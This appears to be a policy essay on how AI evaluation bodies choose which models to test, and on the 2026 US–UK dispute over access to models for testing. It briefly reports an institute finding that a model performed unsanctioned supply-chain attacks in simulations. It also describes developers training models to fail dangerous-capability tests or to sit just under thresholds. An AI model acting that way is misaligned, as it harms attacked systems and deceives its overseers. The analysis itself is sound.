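Staff at an evaluation body can rank models and plan how deeply to test each one, but a minister may want them to test something else, and a developer or its government may refuse access to the top-ranked model. Inspectorates have long faced political pressure over their priorities. Baldwin and Black (2016), in *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation*, drew on a decade of interviews, mostly with British regulators, to explain why agencies choose the risks they do. The choice depends partly on how officials think about risk, on practical limits such as law and money, and on what keeps the support of politicians and the public.

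### What drives priorities besides risk

Agencies tend to overlook dangers they have no power to reduce. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, officials at the responsible American agency knew that new offshore drilling technology posed serious environmental risks. Because no rules covered the technology, the agency could not act on those risks and in practice left them out of its work.

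A danger can also be nobody's responsibility. Investigators of the 2005 explosion at Buncefield, an English fuel depot, found that nobody involved in planning or regulating the site had considered what an explosion would do to people living nearby. Two agencies inspected the depot jointly, but the Health and Safety Executive gave it a higher priority than the Environment Agency did, and this caused conflict over the inspections. The investigators told them to agree on a common ranking.

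Funding also affects regulators' priorities. Environmental regulators in Britain and Ireland depend on licence fees, and sites in higher risk categories pay more, so a regulator loses income when it moves a site to a lower category. Operators also want inspections in return for their fees, which favours visits to single sites over work on problems that many sites share.

Frequent small problems take attention away from rare large ones. Inquiries into mining and chemical disasters found that safety inspectors had concentrated on slips and trips rather than explosions. Before the Royal Bank of Scotland failed in 2008, its supervisors at the Financial Services Authority were busy with mis-sold financial products and the aftermath of an insurer's collapse. They spent little time on the possibility that a big bank would fail, because they thought it unlikely.

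Other priorities come from public pressure. Ireland's environmental regulator treats bad smells as a risk because they cause most of the complaints it gets about licensed sites. The Dutch environment ministry's inspectorate had a separate category, "social impacts", for issues that were attracting political and media attention.

Even an agency that tries to choose systematically has to keep its own staff happy. In 2009 and 2010, senior staff at Scotland's environmental regulator picked about six problems for special projects. They worried that the "pet projects of the loudest shouters" would win, so the next year they consulted managers across the organisation, listed the top ten problems and cut the list to six or seven. They still spread the projects across departments to avoid seeming to favour anyone.

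These cases show that such pressures exist, but not how often they draw attention away from a more serious risk. The Scottish account, for example, rests on interviews with a few managers and the agency's own publications. Departing from a technical score is also not always a mistake, since people living beside a waste site have good reason to care about the smell. Baldwin and Black advise regulators to admit when public concern has influenced a choice, and warn them against picking popular issues over less visible but more serious ones.

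### The same pressures on AI evaluation bodies

Most evaluation bodies belong to a government department or, in the EU, to the Commission, so they answer to politicians. When the British government renamed its institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Ranking models by risk can't correct a decision like that, because the ranking covers only the harms the body is allowed to study.

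Public alarm can also determine how quickly a model is evaluated. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, recalls that the first Mythos model prompted crisis meetings among finance ministers and central bankers. The UK institute published its findings on that model within six days. The model was also unusually good at hacking, so both risk and politics were reasons to prioritize it. They would be more likely to conflict over a protein-design tool unfamiliar to finance ministers.

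Evaluation bodies also have a reason to favour what they can easily measure. A simulated network attack produces a clear result, such as 17 steps out of 32, but nobody has an equally simple measure of how well a company controls its internal models. Outside the EU, evaluation bodies also can't demand to see those models. They are much like the American drilling officials, who knew about a risk but could not act on it. An evaluation body can at least keep such models on its list and report each year that it has not examined them.

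Governments are also customers of the companies they test. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the British government plans to use frontier AI to defend its departments against cyberattacks. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes technology companies offering ideas to keep their federal contracts while the White House worked with them on secret safety measures. A department that relies on a supplier has a reason to prefer good news about it, so its ministers should not be able to stop an evaluation body from testing that supplier.

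Some political requests are legitimate, and a public body can't ignore them all, but it should keep them out of the risk score. Suppose a minister wants an urgent test of the invented Model C, which scores 16 (impact 4 × probability 4). Staff could justify the test by raising the probability to 5, which would bring C level with Model B at 20. But their records would then contain an estimate that nobody believed, and any later check of the scores' accuracy would be less reliable. It is better to leave the score at 16 and write "tested at the minister's request" beside it. At the end of the year, anyone can then count how many of the body's 15 or so studies went to such requests.

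### How the UK institute lost and regained access

In autumn 2026, the White House temporarily stopped the UK institute from testing some of the most important models on its list. The dispute followed several months of growing American control over who could use new models.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 June | Axios reports that the White House has asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 |
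| Early September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only, without a British test |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House has asked both companies to hold new models back from the UK institute |
| 25 September | A British official confirms the report |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed its decision |

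In June, two White House offices, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By July, the administration was dictating which companies could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

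Anthropic bypassed the UK institute for the first time. The institute was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that same week, so the bypass at first looked like one company's decision. Ruberry (2026) reported fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models, in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

The Office of the National Cyber Director was also behind the request to withhold models from the UK (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to test new models first to make sure that American systems were secure before partners got them, and "because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

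The security argument is reasonable for a model like Mythos 5.1, which is designed for cybersecurity and life sciences and had not been released to the public. If such a model can find unknown weaknesses in American networks, defenders need time to fix them. The argument is much weaker for the three models launched on 22 September, because withholding them from British testers would not keep them from anyone who could already buy access. Testers often get versions without safeguards, which are more dangerous than the public ones, but giving a few specialists in an allied government access to them still adds little risk.

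The claim about a consistent policy is hard to assess. The UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). This could fit a policy of letting the United States go first if the American review had finished early enough, but outsiders could not check this because the White House had not published its testing framework.

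It is also unclear how far Anthropic's refusal was its own choice. Butcher writes that a White House order prompted the company to restrict access to Mythos 5.1, but the request became public only about three weeks after the model's release, and Anthropic declined to comment. An evaluation body that treated every refusal as a sign of carelessness could therefore have penalised Anthropic for following its government's instructions.

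The reversal followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, relies on the Telegraph for the news and notes that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had responded. Later events support the report. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers can't switch them off, so OpenAI must have helped, though the institute doesn't state whether it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release.

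The interruption lasted 17 days, counting from the first newspaper report to the second. For Anthropic's most powerful model, it lasted at least five weeks, about as long as a full sequence of light, standard and elevated tests would take.

### How voluntary access biases the results

When developers or their governments decide what a body may test, its results can misrepresent the whole field even if every test is accurate. Suppose a body is allowed to test eight of 12 frontier models and finds serious flaws in two. If three of the four untested models also have serious flaws, the rate is 25% among the models it tested but 42% across all 12.

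The public record also misleads people about individual companies. Both known flaws come from developers that cooperated, so customers may conclude that the others are safer. This happened to some extent in September, when the UK institute published its finding about GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks. The institute could not run the same test on Mythos 5.1, so only OpenAI's new flagship got the bad publicity.

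An evaluation body can deal with part of the problem by reporting a range. In the example, two of the eight models it tested are flawed and it couldn't test the other four, so between two and six of the 12 are flawed, or 17% to 50%. Testing the eight more thoroughly would make the body surer about them, but the range would still be wide because of the four missing models.

In theory, competition can push developers to accept testing. Suppose three developers' models have a 10%, 30% and 50% chance of a serious flaw. Customers don't know which is which, so they assume the average, 30%, for any developer that refuses testing. The safest developer therefore gains by accepting. Customers then assume 40% for the other two, so the next safest also gains by accepting, and only the most dangerous still refuses.

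This works only if customers notice refusals and developers are free to accept testing. The White House request removed that freedom. If even the safest developer has to refuse, customers learn nothing about its models from the refusal. An evaluation body should therefore publish the reason for each missing test if it can, and at least distinguish between a developer that declined, one that did not answer and one whose government intervened.

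### Ways to get access after a refusal

A legal right to test models would be the most direct remedy. The EU AI Office has one, but the UK institute does not, and the legislation under discussion in autumn 2026 would not have created one. Butcher reports that Narayan planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to tighten the rules on how companies that run critical national infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. This could give the institute better incident data, but not access to unreleased models. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain. As Jones describes it, the bill would also require the government to monitor and restrict possible precursors. It is a private member's bill, and few of those become law without government support.

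A company can avoid even a strong testing law by keeping a model out of the country, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 for other reasons. The EU's powers apply mainly to models on the European market, so they might not have covered Mythos 5.1 either, although a model that is good at hacking can threaten European networks from anywhere. A legal duty would still help with models that companies want to sell in a country. It would give a company a reason to refuse a request like Washington's, which seems to have had no legal basis.

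Agreements between governments are quicker to make. The United States wanted to review models first rather than keep them from Britain for good, so an agreement could let both countries test at the same time or set a deadline for the American review. If the UK institute had to wait for a 30-day American review before running all three tiers of tests, it would finish more than nine weeks after the Americans got the model, whereas it could finish in about five if both started together. CAISI and the UK institute have already tested Kimi K3 jointly. But governments can withdraw from such agreements as quickly as they make them, so each body still needs its own way to get access to the models.

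The remaining option is to test the public version as a customer. The UK institute could do this with Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna without anyone's help, but its results would come too late to influence the release, and it could test the models only with their safeguards on unless it broke them. It could not test a model like Mythos 5.1 this way, because Anthropic distributes it through programmes that vet each user. If governments increasingly decide who may use the most capable models, evaluators will be unable to test the most important models as customers.

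### Why so many published tests are of Chinese models

The UK institute and CAISI have published separate or joint tests of GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, all Chinese models. Selecting models purely by risk could explain this. Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models, so the UK institute's rule of testing whichever is likely to be most capable leads it to Chinese models. There is also usually no confidentiality agreement to stop testers from publishing their findings.

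National interest could produce the same list. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry and told CAISI in 2025 to assess foreign AI systems for security flaws and malign foreign influence. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models that September, it also measured how often they repeated the Chinese government's narratives. This has little to do with hacking or biological weapons, though it may be worth knowing. Publishing a finding that Chinese models are weaker or less secure than American ones also helps promote American companies.

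CAISI's silence about American models makes the second explanation more plausible. The Associated Press has reported that CAISI no longer publishes its research, and the assessments it released in 2026 include those of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The silence might have an innocent reason, such as companies refusing to let CAISI publish anything about their unreleased models. But the UK institute also depends on companies' goodwill and has published unflattering findings about models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so voluntary access doesn't rule out such publication.

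The American review framework adds to the imbalance because it covers only closed models. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) contrasts the makers of these models with Meta and Nvidia, which develop open ones. Leading closed American models therefore get a secret review and leading Chinese models get a public test, while open American models may get neither. If Chinese models are tested in public because they are open, the same reason applies to open American models.

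Both motives are probably at work, and more strongly at CAISI than at the UK institute. The evidence is not good enough to separate them, because the most capable open-weight models are Chinese. Evaluation bodies could settle the question by announcing a rule in advance, such as a public test, every three months, of the two open-weight models that score highest on general benchmarks, regardless of country. If a body then skipped an American model in favour of a lower-ranked Chinese one, everyone could see it and ask why.

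Even a test chosen for political reasons can be accurate and useful. The joint report on Kimi K3 gave American and British defenders the same warning and included results for leading American models. Political selection creates bias by limiting which evaluations the public can read.

### Whether to publish the criteria

The EU publishes the criteria it uses to decide which models pose systemic risk, while the United States keeps its threshold for a covered frontier model classified. Each approach has an advantage.

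Keeping a test secret makes it harder to cheat. A developer that knows the exact tasks can train its model to fail them, or to score just below the threshold. Volkswagen programmed cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them, and some American officials appear to have done more to reduce pollution on days when they knew monitors would be running. Attackers could also use a detailed benchmark of hacking ability to learn which techniques the security agencies fear most.

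The American arrangement only partly protects against cheating, because developers, who have the most to gain from it, may see the threshold while the public does not. It is better to keep the tasks secret than the general standard.

Publishing data and code lets outsiders find mistakes. England's hospital regulator published both its scores and its ratings, which allowed researchers to discover that the scores didn't predict poor care. Chicago released the code for its restaurant model, and outsiders learned from it that the model was partly predicting which inspector would visit. Nobody outside government can check a classified benchmark this way, so errors in it could last for years.

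Secrecy also makes equal treatment harder to guarantee. The security agencies set the American threshold, and the director of the NSA decides which models cross it. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer networks, so it may have its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. The director has to consult the National Cyber Director, but that official's office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 and asked both companies to hold models back from Britain. Developers can't contest the benchmark, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objected. The government could address much of this criticism without declassifying anything by letting developers appeal to experts with security clearances who work for neither the NSA nor the National Cyber Director.

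Published criteria also have drawbacks. For example, a developer can plan its training to stay just below 10^25 operations. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold limits this problem, because a developer knows which factors the Commission will consider but can't be sure its model will avoid designation.

Publishing a standard also commits a regulator to defending it after something goes wrong. The Financial Conduct Authority, one of the FSA's successors, has published its definition of a regulatory failure. Total consumer losses of less than £30 million don't count and losses of more than £150 million do, while cases in between depend on who lost the money. By the authority's reasoning, 20,000 people losing £3,000 each is worse than 600,000 people losing £100 each, although both groups lose £60 million. Baldwin and Black doubted whether politicians and the public would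 accept such limits once people had lost money. An AI evaluation body that published how much help with a biological weapon it considered tolerable would find its limit even harder to defend. But it needs a limit to interpret its own results, and ministers should know what that limit is before an attack happens.

The two sides disagree less if each kind of information gets its own rule:

| Information | When to publish it |
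|---|---|
| Criteria for choosing models, and their weights | Before the year's testing starts |
| General description of the level of ability that causes concern | Before testing |
| Models considered, models tested and the reason for each choice | Every three months |
| Refusals, and who was responsible | As soon as the deadline for access passes |
| Conclusions about a model | After the developer has had time to fix any flaws |
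| Test tasks, attack methods and dates of surprise checks | Not while they are still in use |

A body may sometimes have to leave a model off the quarterly list, for instance because the model's existence is a commercial secret. It could then publish the number of omissions and show the full list to a parliamentary committee or an independent auditor, who could check whether the omitted models all came from one company or country.
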